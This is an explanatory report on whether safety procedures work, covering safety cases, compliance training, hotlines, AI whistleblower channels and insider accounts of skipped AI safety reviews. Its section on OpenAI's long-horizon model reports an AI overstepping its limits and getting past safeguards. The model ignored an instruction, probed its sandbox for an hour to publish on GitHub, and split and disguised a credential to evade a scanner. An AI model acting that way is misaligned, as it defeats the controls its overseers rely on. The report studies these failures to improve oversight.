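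In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft missed its goal. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced all the work on it to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. Officials accepted it during a slide presentation, although about 40 percent of the risks, including the one that proved fatal, had not been properly resolved. The document also did not address the lack of fire suppression in the compartment where the fire later started.

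Whether this was means–ends decoupling depends on what the policy required. If it required a completed safety case, the ministry carried it out in full and the crew were no safer. If it required finding and controlling every serious hazard, the manufacturers left much of it undone. A vague definition of the task can therefore make unfinished work look like finished work that failed. The same problem arises in Ontario, where "used a checklist" could mean a careful conversation or a nurse ticking boxes alone.

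Auditors did not necessarily catch such failures. A former railway inspector told an earlier inquiry into British rail safety that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave found the same weakness in audits of military safety cases. Anthropic's yearly third-party review is also limited to procedure.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. The inquiry recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short, give maintainers and operators a major role, and call them "risk cases". The new name mattered because people asked to show that an aircraft is safe will look for reassuring evidence, and asking them what could go wrong gives them a reason to look for faults instead. But an inquiry into one crash cannot show how often safety cases work, because fires that safety cases prevent do not lead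 to inquiries.

### Fantasy documents and safety clutter

A competent team could have found the Nimrod's fire risk, but some plans are for disasters that nobody knows how to handle. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents". One example was the oil industry's plan for a very large tanker spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, the response was slow and disorganized. Even a prompt response would probably have failed, because nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from a spill that large in open water.

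Clarke argued that these plans work mainly as persuasion. They reassure the public that an organization has an unfamiliar danger under control, and they often reassure the planners too, who need not be lying. For example, planners could make evacuation before a nuclear war seem manageable by likening it to evacuation before a hurricane. A plan that cannot achieve its stated aim may still be useful if it gets equipment bought or tells people whom to call. It becomes dangerous when officials permit an activity because they believe the plan would work.

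Useless procedures can also accumulate one at a time. Andrew Rae, David Provan and colleagues (2018) used the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that people carry out in the name of safety without making the work safer. Clutter builds up when organizations duplicate a check, apply it to work it does not suit, or specify it in more detail than the risk warrants. Almost anyone can propose a new form after an accident, but removing one is harder because whoever does so risks being blamed for the next accident.

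Clutter takes up staff time, and it can also make a good procedure less effective even when staff follow it. Engineers who have to fill in twelve forms, for example, may give little thought to the one that matters. But it is easy to mistake a useful check for clutter. A test for a rare hazard may find nothing for years and still be worth running, so staff who complain that it never finds anything have not shown that it is useless.

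### Strict rules in opaque fields

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argued that enforcing procedures more strictly can make results worse in opaque fields, where observers have difficulty seeing what organizations do, working out what causes what, and measuring results. The paper's examples come from voluntary sustainability standards, such as Fairtrade labels.

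Wijen identifies three sources of opacity. Many interacting causes make it hard to predict what a practice will do. Organizations follow many different practices, so a newcomer may copy a bad one. Organizations can also pretend to comply, because much of what they do is invisible to outsiders. People who run a standard therefore have good reason to write detailed, uniform rules, reward compliance, monitor closely and teach everyone the same "best practices".

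These measures get people to comply, but they can defeat the standard's purpose. Wijen cites critics of Fairtrade who reported that its ban on child labor could reduce a poor family's income, which could make the children less likely to go to school. A rule that suits one region may not suit another, and a farmer who knows a better local solution may not be allowed to use it.

Strict enforcement raises the first factor in the formula, how often a standard is followed, and may lower the second, how much it helps when followed. Suppose organizations follow a flexible standard in half of all cases, and it prevents 10 injuries per 100 cases where they do. Overall, it prevents 5 injuries per 100 cases. If a rigid version is followed in 95 percent of cases but prevents only 4 injuries per 100 of them, the overall figure falls to 3.8. If it prevents 8, the figure rises to 7.6. In this example, the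 rigid version prevents more injuries overall unless it cuts the effect per case by nearly half.

Wijen's argument is conceptual and does not measure how much strictness lowers the second factor. Some uniform rules also plainly help. Wijen lists health care among the opaque fields, yet in the eight-hospital study the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 56 to 83 percent after the checklist was introduced. Earlier research had linked such treatment to fewer infections. A field can be opaque as a whole and still contain tasks whose effects researchers understand well, and strict rules make the most sense for those tasks.

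Wijen suggests three ways to soften the trade-off: consider a rule's side effects before imposing it, select and train members so that they share the standard's goals, and add local versions of the rules to a small universal core. The second is the hardest to rely on with companies that have strong financial reasons to want a particular answer.

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, objected that Wijen, like Bromley and Powell, had used "decoupling" for two different problems. They argued that policy–practice decoupling is about how organizations keep their legitimacy, while means–ends decoupling is about ineffective methods, which they considered a technical matter for another branch of organization theory. They also rejected the idea that goals stay fixed while methods drift away from them, because people often choose goals to suit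 the methods they have.

The complaint about labels matters mostly to theorists. Knowing which theory explains a useless checklist doesn't help a patient, and the formula doesn't require its two factors to share a theory. The point about goals matters more in practice. A company that can measure only some dangers may gradually come to define safety as passing the tests it has, and its records will then show no gap between means and ends. Some ends are harder to redefine, because outcomes such as whether a patient died within 30 days of surgery don't depend on the goal the hospital chose.

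Haack and Schoeneborn also called Wijen's trade-off static. When a company publicly promises more than it does, critics may hold it to the promise, and its managers may change their practices to avoid looking like hypocrites. Policy–practice decoupling could then be a stage on the way to a policy that works. But this depends on critics seeing the gap, which is difficult in an opaque field.

Athanasopoulou and colleagues looked for companies that had kept means–ends decoupling low. They compared the social and environmental programs of two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. They judged the success of 13 programs by whether both managers and the intended beneficiaries thought the program had achieved its aim. In three cases only the managers thought so, and the researchers sided with the beneficiaries.

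The water utility and one of the mining companies did well. Their local managers learned what was happening in particular communities and changed the programs to fit, which the researchers call an experimental approach. The other two companies collected information centrally and standardized their programs, with little regard for their effects. Twelve interviewees at the two successful companies said, unprompted, that social responsibility increased profits, and nobody at the other two did. Seventeen people at the less successful companies said it reduced risk, compared with four at the successful ones. Crilly and colleagues found a similar contrast between companies that carried out their policies and companies that faked them.

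Four companies are too few to establish that experimentation caused the better results, and some of the evidence about beneficiaries' views came from the managers. The finding is still a problem for regulators because, as Athanasopoulou and colleagues point out, outsiders find experimentation harder to evaluate than consistency. The approach that seems to work better is therefore also easier to fake.

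### What pre-deployment tests missed at OpenAI

AI developers rely heavily on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. After OpenAI gave some staff access to it, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

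In one incident, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the results. Earlier models had given up at such barriers.

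In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. It stated that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

Tests designed for models that work briefly could easily miss this behavior, because a model that stops after ten minutes cannot spend an hour looking for a weakness. Controls that judge one action at a time can also miss it, because each step may look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the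 new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behavior, so testing must be combined with limited, monitored use. That is reasonable, and it changes how the formula applies to the case. The tests alone did nothing against these failures, but the larger procedure of testing, limited release and monitoring found them. It did not prevent all the consequences, because other contestants had already seen and used the method before OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub submission. This was harmless because the model had only published a better way to train a small model. If it had published stolen data or a working cyberattack, nobody could have recalled those either.

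The replay was also an easier test than the next new failure will be, because OpenAI had built the safeguards with the replayed incidents in mind. The break-in at Hugging Face the same month started in a cybersecurity evaluation, not in ordinary use by staff. It shows that fixing the failures found in one setting may leave another exposed, but it does not show that the new monitor failed.

### Why AI risk is an opaque field

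Wijen did not discuss AI, but all three sources of opacity are present in it. A model's behavior depends on its training, its tools, the instructions it encounters and how long it keeps working, and these interact. In the GitHub incident, two sets of instructions conflicted, the sandbox had a flaw, and the earlier models had not persisted long enough to reveal the danger. Developers' practices also differ, including their thresholds and who is in charge, and there is no record of catastrophes from which to judge whose practices are best. Finally, outsiders see little of what happens inside the companies. They know about the two incidents because OpenAI chose to describe them.

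AI is easier to study than cocoa farming in one respect. A developer can record everything a model does, rebuild the situation and run it again with a different safeguard, whereas nobody can rerun a village's economy. OpenAI's replays were imperfect because a model does not always repeat its behavior, but better experiments might reduce some of the opacity. Developers have much less evidence about dangers that no model can yet cause. A plan to contain a model far more capable than any existing one could be a fantasy document, especially if nobody has tried its main steps on a weaker model.

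Wijen's dilemma thus applies to anyone who writes rules for AI testing. A fixed list of evaluations would be easy to enforce, but a company could pass all of them with a model that is dangerous in new ways. Companies that choose their own tests can keep up with new models, but they can also drop a test that threatens a launch. A regulator could keep some of the enforceability and some of the flexibility by requiring companies to learn from failures instead of prescribing the tests. It could require developers to disclose every serious failure they found after a model had passed their evaluations, and to say how they changed the evaluations as a result. That would give outsiders some evidence about the second factor, which compliance records leave out. The number of disclosed failures would need careful interpretation, however, because a company that monitored its models badly would have fewer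 to disclose.

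## What compliance training and complaint procedures change

For decades, employers have tried to reduce discrimination, harassment and clicks on fraudulent emails with training courses, complaint procedures, committees and hotlines, which are also the usual parts of a corporate compliance program. Unlike AI catastrophes, these problems are common enough for researchers to count. Some of the measures helped, some made little difference, and a few seem to have done harm.

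### Diversity programs at 708 workplaces

Larger American employers must report the race and sex of their staff, by job category, to the federal government each year. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) matched these reports from 708 private workplaces with interviews in which personnel managers said when each of seven kinds of diversity program had started and whether it had ended. Using data from 1971 to 2002, they estimated how the makeup of each workplace's management changed after a program began, allowing for the labor market, other personnel policies and the general trend.

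The table shows the estimated change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. The odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it. For a small group, a 10 percent rise in the odds is therefore close to a 10 percent rise in its share.

| Program | White women | Black women | Black men | Workplaces with it in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% | 63% |
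| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% | 19% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% | 11% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change | 39% |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% | 19% |
| Networking programs | +8% | No clear change | −9% | 19% |
| Mentoring programs | No clear change | +24% | No clear change | 11% |

Plans, committees and full-time staff, which all make a particular person or group responsible for progress, had the most consistent results. The gains were still small in absolute terms. At the average workplace that set up a committee, the estimated share of white women among managers rose from 23.0 to 26.2 percent, and the share of black women rose from 1.4 to 1.8 percent. Training was twice as common as committees but brought no clear gain for any group.

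Training worked better for white women at workplaces that had also made someone responsible for diversity. After training began, white women and black men gained ground at federal contractors, while white and black women lost ground at other employers. Federal rules told contractors to appoint an official with authority, resources and access to top management, which may explain the difference. Becoming a contractor did not by itself increase diversity, but a federal compliance review did. After a review, the odds for white women and for black men each rose by about 8 percent.

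The programs were not randomly assigned. A new chief executive who wanted to promote more women might set up a committee in the same year, and the resulting gains would then be wrongly attributed to the committee. Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with its own past, which removes any lasting difference between employers. They also found similar results when they looked only at workplaces that eventually adopted a given program. Neither check rules out a change in leaders' priorities that coincided with the new committee. The federal job categories also put nearly all managers in one group, so the gains may have been mostly among junior managers.

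The programs worked no better for early adopters than for late ones. By contrast, early adopters of the executive incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac studied used them more faithfully than late adopters did. An employer that sets up a committee because other employers have one may therefore still get results, if someone is responsible for producing them.

### Harassment training and grievance procedures

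Complaints are a poor measure of harassment because a good course may teach people to recognize and report more of it. Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, instead used women's presence in management as an indirect measure. Women often quit after harassment, so a program that reduces it should leave more of them in management. The study followed 805 companies from 1971 to 2002 and appears to draw on the same survey as the 2006 study, so the two are not independent tests.

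Training for managers had the best results. It taught them to spot harassment, step in and help victims use the complaint process. After companies introduced it, the shares of white, black and Asian-American women in management rose. Where women held less than 6.7 percent of management jobs, the estimated gain for white women was 16 percent. Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women gained 14 to 16 percent, but only where women held more than 37.5 percent of management jobs.

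Training for all employees usually listed forbidden acts and their punishments. No group gained after companies introduced it, and the share of white women in management fell. Laboratory experiments suggest one reason: men who already scored high on a scale of likelihood to harass often scored even higher after this kind of training.

Grievance procedures produced no average gain for any group, and the share of Asian-American women fell. The shares of black, Hispanic and Asian-American women all fell at companies with the fewest women managers, but at companies with the most, those losses disappeared and the share of Hispanic women rose. Dobbin and Kalev think this is because women managers are more likely to believe a complaint. Manager training did not improve the results of the grievance procedures.

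The indirect measure is the study's main weakness, since many things besides harassment affect how many women become managers. Manager training might have worked by signaling that the company wanted to promote women. The researchers doubt this, because diversity training would send the same signal and did not have the same effect. They also divided the results by three programs, four groups of women and four levels of women in management, which makes 48 estimates. Two or three of these would look statistically significant by chance alone. The researchers suggest that white women did worse where more managers were women because of a backlash from men who felt their dominance threatened. This is plausible but hard to refute, because under their theory more women managers can either help or hurt.

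The finding about managers shows that training can work, despite what a simple reading of the 2006 study suggests. The useful course taught people in authority what to do about a colleague's behavior, while the less useful one told everyone what not to do.

### Why grievance procedures can backfire

A grievance procedure depends on victims coming forward, and they have good reasons not to. Dobbin and Kalev cite a survey of federal workers in which 66 percent of women who filed complaints faced retaliation. Women who complained also fared worse in their careers and health than women who experienced similar harassment and kept quiet. This may partly be because the worst cases are the most likely to lead to complaints, but an employee deciding whether to file would reasonably see the gap as a warning.

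Harassment complaints often achieve little. In a later policy report, Dobbin and Kalev explain that companies usually require evidence of serious and persistent harassment, so they turn away someone who reports a single incident and wait for matters to get worse. Confidentiality rules stop investigators from asking about earlier incidents and keep other victims from learning that they are not alone. Even when a company does punish the harasser, it may not tell the person who complained, who then quits believing that nothing happened.

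Managers may also recast a case as a personality conflict, as Krieger and colleagues described. If two women complain about the same supervisor a year apart and the company treats each case as a failure to get along, its files will record two unrelated quarrels, and the pattern will be lost even if nobody tried to hide it. Yet courts often give the employer credit for having the procedure.

Mediation can give complainants a hearing instead of burying their complaints. The US Postal Service has a program in which the two sides hear each other out, and 90 percent of participants in a long-term study were satisfied with it. About 30 percent of complainants received an apology, which companies avoid in formal proceedings because it amounts to an admission of guilt. However, satisfaction is not evidence that discrimination fell, and Dobbin and Kalev warn that mediation may be a poor fit when one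 side has much more power or when dismissal is the only reasonable remedy. They also recommend ombuds offices, where an independent person outside the chain of command gives confidential advice, but say these alternatives need more research.

### A randomized trial of phishing training

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, over eight months. The hospital system randomly assigned employees to five groups. Four groups saw different versions of the training page when they clicked, and a control group saw only an error message.

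Across ten fake emails, the trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.6 percent of the control group clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 31 percent on one about vacation policy. Employees who had just taken the annual security course clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year, so the course did not seem to help.

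One reason for the small effect is that employees completed only 24 percent of the training sessions. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive session had 19 percent lower odds of failing later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Each additional static-page session an employee completed was associated with higher odds of failing. Neither result establishes cause, because the trial randomized who was offered training but not who completed it.

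*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reached a much more favorable conclusion. It reported a 52 percent fall in susceptibility within six to eight months and treated a downward trend over the year as evidence that training worked. Such trends are easy to misread when one email can fool twenty times as many people as another. A company that sent its most convincing emails first would see an improvement even if nobody had learned anything. The study used randomized groups and adjusted for the month, but it acknowledged that this did not remove every such problem.

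*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution, based on the records of 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for people who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails, or explained the emotional tricks involved, could largely remove this effect. The university did not randomize the pages, so the finding about their design is less certain than the San Diego result.

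A small average improvement helps even less when an attacker needs only one mistake. Suppose that 100 employees receive a phishing email and each has a 10 percent chance of clicking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one clicks is 99.997 percent. Training that lowers each person's chance to 8.3 percent reduces the chance of at least one click only to 99.98 percent. A company that wants to stop the attack has to make a single click harmless, for example by requiring a physical security key to log in.

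### Hotlines and what happens to the reports

Employees often know about misconduct before anyone else who might act on it. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, cites figures from an association of fraud examiners showing that frauds discovered through tips had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 for those that outside auditors found and 36 for those that law enforcement found. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required listed American companies to give employees an anonymous way to report accounting concerns.

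Eugene Soltes, of Harvard Business School, tested such hotlines by using them. He sent four inquiries to each of nearly 250 companies, about accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination, and asked how to respond. One-fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. About 10 percent did not respond promptly. The companies could have found these basic failures by testing their own hotlines. Soltes's test could not show whether the companies that answered promptly would have investigated properly, so it probably understates the problem.

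In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, all clients of the hotline provider NAVEX Global. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. According to an article in Security Magazine, they had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in total settlements. Accounting concerns, the reason Congress required hotlines, made up only 0.7 percent of reports, while more than half were about personnel matters such as harassment.

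It may seem odd that more complaints go with less trouble. But the number of reports depends both on how many problems a company has and on how many of them employees are willing to report:

reports = problems × share of problems that staff report

Suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 20 percent of them, while another has 50 and its staff report 80 percent. The second company receives 40 reports and the first 20, although the second has half as many problems. Managers at the second company are unaware of 10 problems, compared with 80 at the first. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, compare such reporting to a teenager bringing problems to the family dinner table.

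A rise in reports can still be bad news, because either factor may have gone up. The study also can't show that hotlines prevented the lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, and companies that pay for a leading hotline service may differ from those that don't. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, companies in the study also had fewer lawsuits when managers followed up on reports more often. This finding is more telling, since one would expect it if reports helped because somebody acted on them.

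Even directors do not always act on complaints. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes research on members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. These directors found anonymous allegations less credible and often chose not to investigate them, but devoted significant resources to an identical allegation from a named person. They were especially likely to neglect anonymous allegations that threatened their own reputations. Anonymity can therefore make a report easier to dismiss, even though it protects the person reporting from retaliation.

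### Responsibility, consequences and independent follow-up

Of the measures these studies examined, making specific people responsible for results has the best support. Committees and full-time staff helped every group in the 2006 study, and training worked better alongside them. The harassment results are consistent with this, since the training that helped asked managers to intervene. A grievance procedure also has an office in charge, but that office's job is to process complaints, which it can do perfectly while harassment continues. A diversity officer, by contrast, has visibly failed if diversity numbers don't improve.

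The evidence on consequences is more mixed. Workplaces became more diverse after federal compliance reviews and discrimination lawsuits, which suggests that outside pressure got employers to change. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reports that many employees know of no clear penalties for misconduct or expect executives to ignore it when it benefits the company. Employees who believe this have little reason to risk their careers by reporting. But penalties for individuals don't always work. Rating managers on diversity had mixed results, and lists of punishments did not improve harassment training.

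The case for follow-up by someone outside the chain of command is strong, but this practice has the weakest direct evidence. Supervisors cannot fairly investigate complaints about themselves, and the audit committee research suggests that directors have a similar difficulty when their reputations are at stake. None of these studies compared independent investigators with ordinary ones. The diversity committees that did well were internal, but they usually drew members from several departments, so no single manager controlled them.

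### Reporting channels at AI companies

In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) reported that OpenAI had created an anonymous hotline and had said it was removing some of the more onerous terms from its agreements. The company later published its policy on raising concerns.

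Anthropic has an anonymous reporting channel. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, or to hide that such an agreement exists. Its most useful provision may be that at least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted Risk Report, and staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions. An employee who knows that a test failed can therefore check whether the report mentions it. Without that access, employees would have little use for the reporting channel, because they couldn't tell whether the report was wrong.

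California's SB 53 turned part of this into law. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It must send the employee monthly updates on the investigation and any response. Officers and directors must receive the reports and responses at least quarterly, but the company need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Employees can also report to the Attorney General or federal authorities. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

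The monthly update addresses a common failing of grievance procedures, which is that complainants never learn what happened. But the company can have its own legal department investigate, and nothing in the whistleblower provisions requires the company to correct the problem. The provisions also cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a test environment is connected to the internet might not qualify, and neither would a contractor. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of law, but the engineer may have seen something dangerous that broke no law.

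Other laws are broader. New York's general whistleblower statute protects former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff. It covers any practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, though it does not require an internal hotline. The EU's whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since August 2026, it has also protected people who report violations of the AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office has its own anonymous channel for such reports.

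Almost nothing is public about how often AI company staff use these channels or what comes of their reports. Anthropic's policy provides for quarterly updates to the board but not for public figures. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make to the state, but it will not count reports that stay inside the companies. Researchers therefore cannot yet study internal reports at AI developers as Stubben and Welch did at NAVEX's clients. A company could receive no reports because it has no problems or because nobody trusts the hotline.

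### How far the evidence carries over to catastrophic risk

The phishing results apply most directly to AI companies, because a thief could use the same kind of email to steal a model. The thief needs only one employee to click, so a developer that relied on annual training to protect a dangerous model would be ignoring good evidence.

Fear of retaliation probably affects AI safety staff too, and in some ways they are worse placed than other employees. If only six people knew that a team had skipped a test, an anonymous report would be easy to trace. Employees may also own shares whose value depends on the next launch. But specialists in high demand can find another job more easily than most people who complain of harassment, and a safety researcher may see raising concerns as part of their work.

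The finding about making a specific person responsible is harder to apply to AI companies. A diversity officer had a figure to improve, which the employer had to report to the government every year. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have no such figure for catastrophic risk, and they could easily end up being judged on whether reports went out on time. Without a measurable result, appointing a responsible person may achieve less than it did in the 2006 study.

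Employees who raise safety concerns are also usually predicting harm rather than reporting past conduct. A hotline operator can recognize a bribery allegation but may not understand a claim that a test underestimates what a model can do. Someone with technical knowledge has to judge that claim, often within days of a planned release, and the people who know most about the test are often those who designed it. Independent follow-up is therefore more important, and harder to arrange, than in an ordinary personnel case.

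AI developers could still use Soltes's method. An outside assessor could agree with a company's board to submit fictitious reports through the company's hotline, such as a claim that a team had dropped an evaluation to meet a launch date. The assessor could then record whether anyone replied, how long it took and whether the report reached a person who could delay the release. Staff might handle a suspected test more carefully than a real report, so the assessor would have to make the reports believable and tell very few people about the exercise.

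## What insiders say about skipped and compressed safety reviews

AI developers publish very little about their staff's internal reports, so most of what outsiders know about safety reviews in practice comes from people who raised concerns outside their company. Some testified in court or resigned with a public statement, and others spoke to journalists, often anonymously. They describe companies skipping reviews, deciding that none was required, rushing them to meet a fixed launch date, denying them staff or computing power, and leaving the people who oversee them uninformed.

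### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Before OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group, it shared a review body called the Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor at the time. The board was supposed to examine new models for serious risks before their release to the public.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft did this without the safety board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that some had used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

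OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee told Tasha McCauley, then a director, about it as she left a meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in a long investigation published in The New Yorker in April 2026. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told them that the required review was "kind of completely ignored". The blogger thezvi quotes the investigation at length in *OpenAI #16* and considers it mostly fair, though inclined to make things look suspicious.

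Other reporters had already published parts of the story. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes a passage from The Atlantic in which Karen Hao, who interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, wrote about a breach of the safety board's protocols that Altman had not been forthcoming about. The reporters may well have talked to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Microsoft's acknowledgement doesn't depend on those people, which makes the India test the best-documented case of a skipped review.

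Kokotajlo also said he had been told that when the safety board learned of the test, from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the system more widely. This claim is secondhand, and Microsoft answered that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved the wider release in early 2023. If true, the claim matters more than his first, because it means the board would have let the product through even if the review had not been skipped.

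### Approvals that nobody had given

In December 2022, Altman assured OpenAI's directors that a joint safety panel had approved several features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who specialized in AI policy, asked to see the documents. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of work by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman had named three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, and the panel had approved only one. The features without approval included fine-tuning the model for particular tasks and deploying it as a personal assistant.

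In this case, the people overseeing the reviews received a wrong report about them, though nobody skipped a review as far as the accounts show. A director who took Altman's word would have believed that the committee had cleared all three features, much as some judges took the existence of a grievance procedure as proof that it worked.

The next dispute was over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. The evidence for it is sworn testimony, the strongest kind of source. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been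 telling the truth, she answered "no", as Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, who wrote back on Slack that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. Kwon wrote the message at the time of the dispute, so later quarrels could not have influenced it. But it is consistent with either a misunderstanding or a lie. Murati's "no" is her judgment of what Altman believed, and sworn testimony is less reliable about other people's beliefs than about what the witness remembers. An OpenAI representative has said the matter was not a big deal.

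Accounts differ on whether GPT-4 Turbo had a safety review. According to the news site Tokenfeed, Murati made sure that the model went through the safety board anyway. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended in court that Altman had released it without a safety review, as Piedmont Exedra reported. The first account is more likely, because Murati was in a position to know and a lawyer's contention is not evidence. If it is correct, the model was reviewed only because Murati checked with others before acting on what Altman had told her.

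In April 2023, The New York Times reported that two employees who reviewed Google's AI products had recommended blocking the imminent release of Bard, the company's first public chatbot. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Jen Gennai, who directed their group, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead.

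Gennai and the unnamed sources disagree about how the document described the risks, but neither side disputes that the reviewers didn't have the final say on the launch. Because Google called the chatbot an experiment, reviewers who might otherwise have been able to block the launch could only advise on it. The public would use the chatbot whether or not it was called an experiment.

After OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, the company hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Yet TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls the India deployment one of the red flags that led to the firing. Both could be true, since directors may stop trusting an executive's statements about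 safety reviews without thinking that any product is dangerous. Outsiders cannot check because the investigation produced no written report, as Tech Brew noted in its summary of the New Yorker article.

### Tests that had to fit a launch date

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Two months later, an anonymous employee told The Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. "We basically failed at the process," the employee said. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was five months old at the release, and the company's testers reportedly had about a week to check the model for catastrophic risks.

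A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, defended the process to the newspaper, saying that a week had been enough to complete the tests. But this person agreed with the employee who criticized the process that the launch date had compressed the work, and said the company was rethinking how it did the tests. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

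The party by itself proves little, since any company has to book a venue in advance. The more important question is whether a bad result in the last days could have delayed the release. OpenAI's later report on the tests, published in August 2024, rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk overall, a level at which the framework allowed release. The result therefore would not have required a delay, and it doesn't show how the company would have handled a worse one.

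Shortening a review can also make testers less likely to find flaws. Suppose they take two weeks on average to find a certain flaw, with the same chance of finding it on any day. They would find it 39 percent of the time in one week and 86 percent of the time in four. A larger team could make up for some of the lost time, but not when tests depend on one another's results. A clean report is therefore weaker evidence of safety after a short review than after a long one, even if the testers ran every test on the list.

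The most serious account of this kind is The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). It reports that months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The reporters saw messages from the exchange, and employees who spoke anonymously said the company added no security measures in response.

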